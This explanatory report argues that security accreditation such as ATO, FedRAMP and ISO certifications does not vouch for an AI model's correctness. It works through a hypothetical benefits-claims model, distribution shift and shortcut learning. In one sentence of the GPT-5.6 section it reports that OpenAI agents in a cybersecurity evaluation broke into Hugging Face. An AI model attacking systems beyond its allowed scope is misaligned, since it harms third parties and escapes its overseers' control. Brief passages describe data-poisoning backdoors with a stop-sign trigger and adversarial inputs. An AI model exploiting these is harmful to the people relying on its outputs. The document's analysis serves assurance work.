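# Assurance of AI Model Behaviour Beyond Cybersecurity Accreditation

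## Security accreditation and learned models

Before a government agency or a large company uses a software system, someone usually has to vouch for its security. Assessors look at who can log in, how the system encrypts its data, how quickly its operators install patches and whether they could restore service after a failure. A senior official or a certification scheme then decides whether the evidence is good enough. Many of these systems now contain an AI model, which can be badly wrong even when everything the assessors examined is in order. For example, a model that learned its task from last year's cases may get most cases of a new kind wrong. This can happen without a break-in, a changed file or an outage, and the security approval stays valid because it never covered whether the model's answers are right. Confidence in the answers needs separate evidence. Behavioural assurance is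 justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a model's outputs and actions meet stated requirements in stated conditions.

### What a security approval covers

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security describe it as protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information. Availability means timely and reliable access to it. Integrity means guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and includes being able to show that a record is authentic.

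Integrity is the term most likely to mislead a newcomer, because its legal definition does not include correctness. If an authorised clerk types a wrong birth date into a database and nobody alters it afterwards, the record has kept its integrity. A model's wrong answer also keeps its integrity if it reaches the user exactly as the model produced it.

A security control is a technical or organisational safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system and its data. Examples are a login check and a rule that two people must approve any change to a live system.

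A security authorisation is an official decision to let a system operate, based on an assessment of its controls. The main US example is the authority to operate, or ATO. The glossary entry *authorization to operate*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a senior official who accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation, based on "an agreed-upon set of security and privacy controls". This definition is a little awkward because the risk is broad enough to include a person wrongly losing a payment, while the evidence concerns only the controls.

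Other schemes supply evidence of a similar kind for different objects:

- FedRAMP covers cloud services. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page describes the programme as a standardised, reusable approach to security assessment and authorisation. An agency that uses a certified service must still complete its own ATO process, under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) set for agencies.
- Common Criteria covers products. Independent licensed laboratories evaluate particular security properties of a product, and the countries in the arrangement recognise one another's certificates.
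- ISO/IEC 27001 covers organisations. In it ISO/IEC (2022), two international standards bodies working jointly, set requirements for an information security management system, roughly the policies and procedures by which an organisation finds and treats its security risks.

Different communities use the words certification, authorisation and accreditation differently, which causes confusion. In older US government usage, certification was the assessment of a system's security controls, which NIST describes as supporting accreditation. Accreditation was the official's decision to let the system run, and NIST defines it in nearly the same way as today's authorisation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, uses certification for an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. It uses accreditation more narrowly, for an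 accreditation body's formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards, so the term applies to the firm that certifies a software system and not to the system itself.

US practice now mixes both usages. The U.S. Code uses the ISO sense when it requires FedRAMP's independent assessors to be accredited, while FedRAMP (2026) now uses "certified" for the cloud services that the statute calls authorised. From here on, "accreditation body" means any body that decides what evidence is needed before a system can be used.

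An approval, whatever it is called, provides assurance only about what its standard covers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element won't provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe, even if the test of the cord is sound.

The US Department of Defense acknowledges the equivalent limit in its guidance on AI cybersecurity. DoD (2025) keeps the requirement that every AI system go through assessment and authorisation, but states that the guide "does not establish AI system performance expectations" and refers readers to a separate toolkit for those. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* guidance has a similar emphasis. It tells agencies to test that identity systems connect, logs arrive where they should, security settings stay in place and staff can carry out recovery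 procedures. It also says that the service "must still perform the work the agency needs", but names no test for that. An agency could check this in the limited pilot that FedRAMP suggests, but it would have to write its own criteria for a correct output.

### How a learned model differs from written code

A hypothetical government agency pays a benefit and uses a model to sort incoming claims into "pay" and "review". Claims marked "pay" go straight to payment, and a caseworker examines those marked "review". The agency built the model from past claims and the decisions its caseworkers had reached on them. The model can mark "pay" on a claim that a caseworker would have stopped, or it can send a valid claim to review and make the claimant wait.

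If a programmer had written the sorting rules by hand, the code would contain lines such as "if declared income is above the limit, review", and a lawyer could check them against the benefit regulations. A learned model has no such lines. Its developers choose a general mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A training algorithm runs the past claims through the function and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the outputs move closer to the recorded answers. If training succeeds, the function sorts claims much as the caseworkers did. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a paper by Smith, Martinez and colleagues from the US Sandia National Laboratories, describes such a component as an "unknown complex phenomenon" that a computer learns from collected data and that is often a black box.

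The model's behaviour comes from its training data. If one regional office was too lenient for years, and its decisions make up much of that data, the model will probably be too lenient as well.

Because the model learns from examples, nobody holds a complete specification of what it should do. The agency can write down some requirements, such as never paying a claim in the name of someone who has died, but if it could have written a rule for every claim, it would hardly have needed a learned model. The examples take the place of those rules, and no document establishes what the model will do with a claim unlike any of them. Ordinary software often has an incomplete specification too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but it is large.

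Repairing a model also differs from repairing written code. A programmer who finds a bug in written code can usually identify the faulty lines, correct them and issue a patch. A model can give a wrong answer even when the code that runs it executes exactly as designed, and the parameters that produced that answer also help produce thousands of right ones. Developers typically add data and train the model again, which can change its answers on claims it used to sort correctly. Someone then has to retest the whole model, including behaviour nobody meant to change.

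Developers normally divide their examples into separate sets before they begin. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, and the validation data to choose between versions of the model and fix settings, such as the risk score above which a claim goes to review. They hold back the test data until the end, then use them to estimate how often the finished model is wrong. The separation matters because a model can fit chance features of its training examples, so its score on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. The validation score also becomes too optimistic once developers have picked the version that did best on it.

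The meaning of a test score depends on a distribution, which describes how often each possibility turns up. Here each possibility is a pair made up of a claim *x* and its correct answer *y*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of meeting that pair. The training distribution is the one from which the training data came. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to claim *x*, its error rate under *P* is the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* when the pair comes from *P*. A test on examples drawn from *P* estimates only that error rate. If the claims in service follow a different distribution *Q*, the model may do better or worse, and the agency can't tell which from the old test.

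A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or correct answers met in service and those in the training or test data. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such weather. The claims-sorting model might be similarly inaccurate for people who earn their living through delivery apps, if the old files contain hardly any of them. A claim about a model therefore has to come with the model's operating domain, the written conditions (users, tasks, inputs, environment, tools) in which the developer claims that the system works.

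### Three causes of a bad output

Suppose the claims-sorting model marks a claim "pay" when it should have gone to a caseworker. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

1. **An attack.** Someone got into the server and replaced the saved model, or changed the threshold in a configuration file. Smith and colleagues list both as ways to subvert a model.
2. **A software fault.** The program that reads the claim form put monthly income in the field for annual income, and the model gave a reasonable answer to the wrong figures.
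3. **A learned error on an honest input.** The claimant filled in the form truthfully and the software passed it on correctly, but the model had learned a pattern that doesn't hold for this sort of claimant.

Security work addresses attacks well. Access restrictions, file-integrity checks and change logs are designed to prevent or expose tampering, such as a swapped model file. The National Academies call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks, and consider access through ordinary cyber weaknesses the most likely source of risk to a military AI system. A benefits office faces fewer determined attackers than an air force, although it does face fraudsters, so its balance of risks may be different. Behavioural assurance should add evidence without reducing security work.

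Security accreditation covers some software faults but not others. Following federal law, FedRAMP defines a vulnerability as something that could help defeat the controls that protect a system against "an unauthorized effort" to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A coding mistake that lets a stranger read the database fits this definition, so the operator has to find and address it. The mix-up between monthly and annual income doesn't help anyone defeat those controls, so a vulnerability scan would not be expected to detect it. Security controls may help indirectly, since a good change log will show when someone altered the form reader, but otherwise ordinary software testing has to find the fault.

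Security work mostly misses learned errors. They involve no unauthorised effort and defeat no control, so they are not vulnerabilities in FedRAMP's sense. They may not be incidents either, because the U.S. Code limits that term to events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violate or threaten to violate a law, a security policy or a similar rule. A long run of wrong decisions on claims could qualify if the decisions were unlawful, but someone would first have to notice that they were wrong.

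The word "drift" can hide the problem because it has different meanings in security accreditation and machine learning. FedRAMP defines drift as change that takes a system away from its intended and assessed state, for example in its configuration, software or user privileges. In machine learning, drift is distribution shift that develops over time in a deployed system, and it can happen even if the system has not changed since it was assessed. A configuration monitoring tool can therefore correctly report no drift while the claims change month by month. Even good maintenance can cause a shift. The National Academies point out that updating a sensor's software may alter the data that a model receives.

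Judging learned errors also requires different evidence. Smith and colleagues rated how much an assessment team needs each item from a model's development. For assessing the supporting infrastructure, they rated the training and evaluation data "low", meaning optional. For assessing the model's performance, they rated both "critical", meaning that the team can't do the job satisfactorily without them. The ratings are practitioners' judgements rather than experimental results, but they are consistent with what the two tasks involve. An official could have a complete and accurate security file that contains no evidence for estimating how often the model is wrong.

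The causes do overlap, most obviously when an attacker poisons the training data by changing some of the recorded answers or planting a feature that will later trigger a chosen output. Smith and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a sticker on a stop sign made a model with such a backdoor read it as a different sign. DoD treats protection of training data as a security matter partly for this reason, and warns that failures there can train models "to make misinformed choices". Controls on the agency's own files help, but they do much less if the data came from a public source that someone had already tampered with. Once the model is in service, the error is part of what it has learned, so a check that the model file is unaltered will pass. The National Academies consider it intractable to test the model's behaviour for every possible trigger, and recommend making the attack hard to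 carry out and monitoring the model in operation for falling performance.

Adversarial inputs are the other overlap. The attacker crafts an input that the unaltered model will get wrong, such as an image with added noise too faint for a person to see, or a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from software that detects people. The attacker may need only the access that any member of the public has. A fraudster who discovered that a certain phrase in the "circumstances" box tends to produce "pay" could submit claims through the agency's website with a valid account, and every access control would work as intended. The fraudster's purpose makes this an attack, but the weakness is something the model learned, and an honest claimant could use the same phrase by chance and get the same wrong answer.

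## How a security authorisation is granted and what it leaves out

Most US federal agencies grant an authority to operate through the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that NIST publishes as SP 800-37. DoD applies the same process to AI systems. Suppose the benefits agency has tested its claims-sorting model and found that it marks "pay" on 4% of the claims that should go to review. The agency then takes the whole system, from web form to servers, through the seven steps. The 4% figure is in the developers' test report, but the official who decides whether to authorise the system may not see it.

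### The Risk Management Framework

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Would the 4% appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The agency's mission, its types of information, its appetite for risk | Named roles, a system boundary, a first risk assessment | Only if someone lists wrong decisions as a risk |
| Categorise | Types of information, and the harm if security fails | An impact level: low, moderate or high | No |
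| Select | The impact level and the standard controls for it | A security plan with a tailored list of controls | Only if the agency writes in a requirement |
| Implement | The security plan | Working controls and an updated plan | No |
| Assess | The controls and the documents about them | A report on which controls work | Only if a selected control concerns performance |
| Authorise | The plan, the assessment report and a list of known weaknesses | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal | Perhaps, as an attachment |
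| Monitor | Changes, scans and repeat assessments | Updated reports, and sometimes a new decision | Only if someone keeps measuring it |

The categorise step sets the impact level, which determines how many controls the system needs. The agency lists the kinds of information in the system and judges the harm if someone disclosed it, altered it or cut off access to it. Limited harm gives a low level, serious harm a moderate one, and severe or catastrophic harm a high one. Claims contain bank details and medical histories, so the agency would probably choose moderate, even if the model were wrong 40% of the time. DoD recommends that teams keep reviewing an AI system's outputs afterwards, but the purpose is to check for new types of data that call for a different level.

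In the select step, the agency starts from a baseline, which is a standard set of controls for the system's impact level, drawn by NIST from its catalogue SP 800-53. Many controls contain blanks that the agency fills in, such as how often to run a scan. The agency can also add controls, or drop those that don't apply and record why. This step is probably the best opportunity to add a behavioural requirement, but the agency doesn't have to add one.

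The assessor then reads documents, interviews staff, tests mechanisms and records whether each control meets its requirement. If accounts stay open after staff leave, the weakness goes into a "plan of action and milestones" with a date for fixing it. The 4% figure doesn't enter the plan this way, because entries come mainly from controls that fell short and no control set a limit on wrong payments. The official may still see the figure if the developers attach their report, and may refuse to authorise the system because of it. The framework permits this because the official accepts a broad range of risk, but it doesn't ensure that the figure is in the file.

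After approval, the agency reviews its controls periodically (at least once a year under DoD's rules), scans for vulnerabilities and analyses the security effects of changes. An agency could do all of this well for years without measuring the 4% again.

### The controls that come closest

Several controls in SP 800-53 have names that sound as if they could cover behaviour.

Developer testing and evaluation (SA-11) is the most promising control. It requires the developer to test the system at a depth and coverage that the agency sets, keep evidence of the results and correct the flaws. The benefits agency could require tests on 500 claims from every regional office and count each wrong "pay" as a flaw, which seems a fair reading of the control. However, SA-11 is mainly about security and privacy, and its enhancements (optional additions to a control) include code analysis, threat modelling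 and penetration testing. DoD lists code analysis and threat modelling among its priorities for AI models, and an assessor who saw good results from both might well mark SA-11 as met. Even if SA-11 is read broadly enough to cover wrong decisions, it has no maximum error rate, so the agency would have to set one.

System monitoring (SI-4) requires an organisation to watch for attacks, signs of attacks and unauthorised use. For AI, DoD also expects monitoring to detect "deviations from expected, trained behavior". That could catch a model that suddenly marks every claim "pay", but not a steady 4% error rate, because a wrong "pay" looks the same as a right one until somebody works out the correct answer.

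The software, firmware and information integrity control (SI-7) does not cover a model that learned the wrong pattern in training, even if the control is read broadly. It requires tools that detect unauthorised changes, and such a model has not changed since training.

Information output filtering (SI-15) requires a check that a program's output matches the expected content. This might stop the model from returning a line of database code, but it would not catch a decision to pay an ineligible claimant, because "pay" is expected content. SI-18, a privacy control, deals with the accuracy of personal information in records. An agency could argue that it also covers the model's decisions, because a decision about a claimant is personal information, but this is a stretch, since correcting one record does not change the model.

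NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are ready-made adjustments of a control baseline for a particular kind of system. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026, because an executive order of 29 September required federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Despite the new name, the planned overlays cover ordinary models. The five overlays are for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes their focus as "protecting the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users".

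The overlay for predictive models would be the relevant one for the benefits agency. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) worked with two examples, predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants' CVs. Screening CVs is much like sorting claims, and two of the sample controls come near to behaviour:

- For impact analysis (CM-4), NIST warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior" and affect accuracy. It wants the analysis of a change to include the model's behaviour as well as security and privacy.
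- For quality metrics (SA-15(1)), NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that misses the metrics the organisation has set. This is close to an acceptance threshold, and an agency could use it for a maximum rate of wrong payments. But NIST describes the metrics as benchmarks for "resilience against known attack types", and the control is not in the moderate baseline.

The limits probably come from the method. NIST is building the overlays by matching controls to a taxonomy of attacks on AI, and every sample control in the outline carries the reference number of at least one attack. Such a taxonomy has no entry for a model that rejects good applicants with no attacker involved, so the method is unlikely to produce a control for it. This could change, because NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps, including any that need new controls, and plans to finish the series in 2027.

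Some of these controls reduce the harm from bad behaviour, though they don't measure the behaviour. NIST applies least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access the job requires, to AI agents as well as people. An agent without access to the payments system can't send a wrong payment. Least privilege limits harmful actions, but it offers little protection when a model's job is to give an answer that someone else will act on.

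### The Defense Department's division of labour

Under DoD's July 2025 guide, the servers, storage and network that host a model, which DoD calls the infrastructure layer, need an authority to operate. The model itself doesn't need one and instead goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only, in which a team checks its software components, code, integrity and supply chain. The results go into the infrastructure layer's authorisation package.

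Three of DoD's instructions look inconsistent at first. The guide sets no expectations for AI performance. Yet DoD asks data scientists and the cybersecurity team to include in the package the results of the model's testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the US government's term for the activities that show whether an AI system does what it should. DoD also says that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though the metrics "should inform risk decisions".

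The most sensible reading is that the security official should know how well the model performs before signing, but doesn't decide how well it has to perform. This makes sense because a security official usually can't judge whether 4% is tolerable in a particular mission, while the people who run the mission often can. It also means that an organisation that replaces its model every few months doesn't need to reauthorise the same servers each time. DoD says that adding a model to an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization", although the official has the final say and a change in risk should lead to a new decision.

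The guide also handles some behavioural evidence well, because it does not treat a good test result as a permanent property of the model. If system administrators change the infrastructure to fix a serious security finding, DoD wants the model retested in case the fix has affected how the model works. A DoD organisation that wants to reuse another's AI system has to check that the TEVV evidence meets the needs of its own use.

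The evidence can still fall between offices in a few places.

- **The threshold.** DoD wrote that thresholds for model efficacy, and standards for how often to monitor performance, "will likely need to be established" by its chief AI office and system owners. Without them an official can read that a model is wrong 4% of the time and have nothing to compare it with.
- **Added models.** When a team adds a model to an approved system, DoD lists the evidence to file: where the model came from, its training background, its scan results and its *cybersecurity* test results. That list omits general TEVV results. DoD asks for them elsewhere in the guide, so this may be loose drafting, but a team that worked only from the list could add a model with no performance evidence.
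- **The consequence of a bad result.** If a team can't fix a high or critical security finding before deployment, the official must either refuse authorisation or justify going ahead in writing. The guide has no equivalent rule for a poor TEVV result.

If the benefits agency worked this way, its security official might see the 4% and assume the benefits office had accepted it, while the benefits office might see a signed authorisation and assume the official had weighed everything in the package. Nobody would have decided whether 4% was acceptable, even though both had done their jobs properly. The authorisation process doesn't close this gap by itself, but a careful programme can, because DoD refers readers to its Responsible AI Toolkit for performance and for some of the roles.

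### What a FedRAMP certification attests

FedRAMP, the programme for cloud services, says it accepts no risk on the government's behalf. Its certification confirms only that a service's security assessment is adequate for agencies to use in their own decisions.

There are two types of FedRAMP authorisation. Rev5 is the older one and relies mostly on documented plans and SP 800-53 controls. FedRAMP 20x, which the General Services Administration announced in March 2025, relies more on measured outcomes. Providers report on Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should achieve, and use automated tools to keep checking them. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider persistently reviews how effective its security training is. 20x therefore measures the outcomes of security work, and a provider could report excellent results for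 a chatbot that misquotes the law.

Each certification also has a class from A to D, which reflects how much information the provider shares and how much reporting and maintenance it commits to. FedRAMP warns that the classes are "unrelated to the overall security" of a service, so a Class C service may be no more secure than a Class B one. FedRAMP also defines class as a category of assurance, from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D. The two descriptions are compatible if assurance means having more evidence to judge by. Neither covers the accuracy of outputs.

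The table shows the position in early November 2026, using counts from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Intended use | Nearest older level | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First entry to the federal market | FedRAMP Ready | Seven |
| B | Small-scale or light use | Low | Twelve from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government |
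| C | Common services across an agency | Moderate | Perplexity under the full rules; ChatGPT, Filevine and about a dozen others from the pilot |
| D | Mission-critical systems | High | None |

These totals include products other than AI services, and they leave out AI that agencies reach through cloud platforms with Rev5 certifications. Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to earn Class C under the complete 2026 rules, and Will named the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture as the agencies that can use it. Anthropic had started the process. In its announcement, Perplexity wrote that it was committed to putting "accurate SI" in the hands of public servants. Its product may well be accurate, but a FedRAMP certification is not evidence of accuracy.

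When FedRAMP began prioritising conversational AI services in August 2025, its criteria covered single sign-on, role-based access, data separation, agency demand and readiness for assessment, but not whether the services' answers were right (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. In its own evidence, however, FedRAMP bars providers from relying on generative AI for certain records of a system's state, because its outputs "do not constitute a factual record".

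The programme's scope also depends on the data involved. According to FedRAMP, an AI coding assistant is in scope when it works on an agency's private code but not when it works on public code, because then no sensitive information is at risk. The assistant could write the same bug in either case. The claims-sorting system would probably be outside FedRAMP because one agency runs it for its own operations. It would still need an authority to operate, and any shared cloud platform it runs on could need certification.

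### Whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fills the gap

An official who wants evidence about the AI itself may ask the supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this standard in 2023. It applies the management-system approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to how an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and the standard's list of controls includes verification, validation and monitoring in operation.

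This comes closer to addressing model behaviour than anything in a security baseline. The 4% error rate would belong in the benefits agency's validation records, and an auditor might ask what the agency had done about it. However, the standard sets no maximum error rate. The organisation chooses its own criteria and can leave out a listed control if it justifies doing so. If the agency decided that 10% was tolerable, documented why and followed its own procedure, a model with an error rate of 4% or even 9% would pass.

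An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a supplier's management system in order, within the scope the certificate states. It doesn't show that a particular model works on a particular agency's claims, which the supplier may never have seen. The certificate fills part of the gap by giving some confidence that somebody is responsible for testing and acts on the results, but an official would still need to see those results.

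### GPT-5.6 under an existing authorisation

In August 2026 a new family of AI models went into government use under an authorisation that predated them.

- On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform, through which other software can call its models. The most powerful models then available to agencies included GPT-5.5.
- On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners that the government had approved, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026).
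- By 8 July, the Commerce Department had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release after weeks of government testing, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.
- Also in July, OpenAI agents that were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- On 4 August, Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that agencies could now use GPT-5.6 models through the authorised ChatGPT Enterprise service. One of the models had been involved in the attack.

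The attack was on another company's platform. It is not evidence that anyone breached the government version of ChatGPT, or that OpenAI failed a condition of its certification.

The April authorisation rested on security evidence. OpenAI says its teams worked through the Key Security Indicators, collecting and validating evidence, and it offers agencies a package that covers the scope of the assessment, the supported features and the division of responsibilities. FedRAMP's marketplace lists the service as a Class C pilot certification with one agency authorisation. More agencies may use the service, since FedRAMP said in a blog post quoted by Will that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies use pilot services.

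When FedRAMP granted the authorisation, it had not assessed GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released two months later, or tested how GPT-5.5 behaved. The indicators concern how a provider secures and runs its service, so FedRAMP did not assess how readily a model would attack other systems or how accurate it would be on an agency's documents.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives "adding models to existing approved AI services" as an example of an adaptive change, provided that federal customer data isn't exposed to new services. The provider must notify its customers within 10 business days after finishing such a change. A new AI capability that uses federal data in a different way, for example by training on it, is a "transformative" change and requires at least 30 business days' advance notice. The distinction again depends on what happens to the data, so a new model that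 gives very different answers from the old one can still count as adaptive.

Under FedRAMP's older process, adding a model was also an adaptive change, but the agency's official had to review and approve it first. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes a process in which an assessor plans tests and the official approves the plan, then examines the results. FedRAMP has since dropped the approval requirement. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) presents that requirement as a major reason companies built separate government versions of their products, which is a reasonable complaint. The old review also concerned security and included no behavioural test, but without it officials have lost a chance to stop and ask for one.

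In April, OpenAI said it would keep expanding the supported features through change notifications. If it treated GPT-5.6 as an adaptive change, the notice would have needed an impact analysis and summaries of the effect on customers and any new risks. FedRAMP also lets providers add anything else they consider relevant, so a notice could include test results on behaviour, but they aren't required.

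According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version of the government service supports only Chat mode, and its search uses stored pages instead of the live internet. A model in that setting has far fewer ways to act on outside systems than an agent with tools, so the break-in is weak evidence about what GPT-5.6 would do in an agency's chat window. It is much stronger evidence for an agency that plans to build agents on the API and has to choose which tools and accounts to give them.

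Some restrictions also make behavioural evidence go out of date. In the government environment, OpenAI requires one exact version of its command-line coding tool, but it offers only the latest family of models and withdraws older ones. An agency that had tested GPT-5.5 on its own permit applications would have to test again once OpenAI withdrew the model. In the meantime, it could use a fixed snapshot of a model, but only for as long as OpenAI kept it available.

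The government testing before the July clearance may have produced useful evidence about GPT-5.6. But that clearance was for general release, and the FedRAMP package does not necessarily include the test results. A security official at an agency would have had to know about the tests, obtain the results and work out whether they applied to the agency's tasks. The Defense Department has the same problem, although the offices involved there are closer together.

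An agency can ask for more. In a May preview of its rules for agencies, FedRAMP (2026) said that agencies must not add security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. A request for the model's error rate on the agency's own permit applications doesn't seem to be a security requirement, though a cautious official might take the rule as a reason not to ask about behaviour.

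## Why models fail when their inputs change

A test result can become misleading even if the model stays the same. The agency's claims-sorting model could make three times as many mistakes as it did in testing because different people have started to apply.

### Error in testing and error in service

As before, *P* is the distribution of the test claims and *Q* that of the claims in service. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define a model's risk under *P* as its average loss:

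*R*(*P*) = the average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over pairs (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*

The loss *L* is a penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the correct one. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *R*(*P*) is the error rate that the test estimates. The agency needs to know *R*(*Q*), the average loss over the claims the model handles in service.

Suppose the model gets 2% of familiar claims wrong, and 30% of claims from people who work through delivery apps, who hardly appear in the old files. (These rates count mistakes in both directions, unlike the earlier 4%, which counted only wrong "pay" decisions on claims that should have gone to review.) If *w* is the share of delivery-app claims, the total error rate is

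(1 − *w*) × 2% + *w* × 30%

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 30% of one type of claim and 2% of all others. If that type makes up 1% of the test set, the overall error rate is 1.98% + 0.30% = 2.28%. If it makes up 20% of the claims in service, the rate is 1.6% + 6.0% = 7.6%. In 10,000 claims, that is 760 mistakes instead of 228, even though neither the model nor any security control has changed.

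The model already had this weakness during testing, but its average error rate didn't show it. Only 30 of every 228 test mistakes would involve delivery-app workers, so an analyst reading the errors might not notice a pattern. An agency that reported the 30% error rate for delivery-app claims separately could work out in advance when the model's overall error rate would become unacceptable. If the limit were 5%, that would happen once delivery-app claims passed about 11% of the total.

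### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of meeting a claim *x* with the correct answer *y* can be split in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* given *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* given *y*)

The three standard types of shift differ in which of these parts changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) is the source of the definitions in the table and the camera example.

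| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P*(*x*), the mix of inputs | *P*(*y* given *x*), the right answer for each input | A vision model trained on daytime images goes into use at night |
| Label shift | *P*(*y*), how common each answer is | *P*(*x* given *y*), what the inputs with that answer look like | More patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms |
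| Concept shift | *P*(*y* given *x*), the right answer for each input | *P*(*x*), the mix of inputs | A town cuts a speed limit from 30 to 20, so a car doing 25 is now speeding |

Usage of the term "label shift" varies a little. Hodge and colleagues also give the arrival of a new class as an example, such as a third kind of decision besides "pay" and "review".

The growth in delivery-app claims is a covariate shift if the benefit rules stay the same. A model that had learned the rules perfectly would perform just as well after the shift, so the harm from a covariate shift depends on what the model learned.

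Under a pure label shift, such as a wave of fraud in which the fraudulent claims look like earlier ones, the 4% figure would still hold because it covers only claims that should go to review. But there would be more of these claims, and so more wrong payments.

Concept shift is more serious than the other types. If the legislature lowers the income limit, a model that was perfect the day before will approve payments to people who no longer qualify, and training it on more of the old data won't help. Real changes often combine several types of shift. A recession brings in new kinds of claimant, changes the share who qualify and may lead to new rules. This makes it harder to correct an old test score, because the usual corrections assume that only one type of shift has occurred.

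An input can be inside a model's operating domain and still be unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, but a rare European sign is inside it and may still have appeared too seldom in training for the model to learn. Delivery-app workers are like the rare European sign, because the agency has to serve them but they may have appeared too seldom in the training data. The model may also fail to flag the problem. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that models cannot robustly detect out-of-distribution data, and that many shifts happen gradually, for example as dirt builds up on a sensor.

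### Shortcut learning

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that happens to predict the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. This could happen to the claims-sorting model as follows:

1. One regional office uses an old paper form and also handles most of the fraud cases. In the agency's files, claims on that form therefore usually went to review.
2. Using the form number reduces errors in training, so the model comes to depend on it.
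3. The test claims come from the same files, where the form number still predicts the answer, so the model scores well.
4. The office switches to the online form. Its fraudulent claims no longer carry the cue, and the model marks some of them "pay".

D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink could carry information from the doctor's examination that was not otherwise in the picture, so a model had to use it to get the best possible score on that data. More pictures from the same clinics would not have changed this. However, the model is meant to help before a doctor has decided what to mark.

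Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the problem across hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient network at Indiana University. They trained one pneumonia model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

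The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
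| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly worse in three of the five outside comparisons. In the other two, which tested the single-hospital models at Indiana, the drops were small enough that they could have been due to chance. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop there.

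The model trained on both hospitals scored much higher than the others, at 0.931, but a good part of that score probably came from recognising which hospital each X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and the software that labelled its images more readily counted possible cases as pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the joint model within each hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the single-hospital models.

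A separate model correctly identified which hospital an image came from for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

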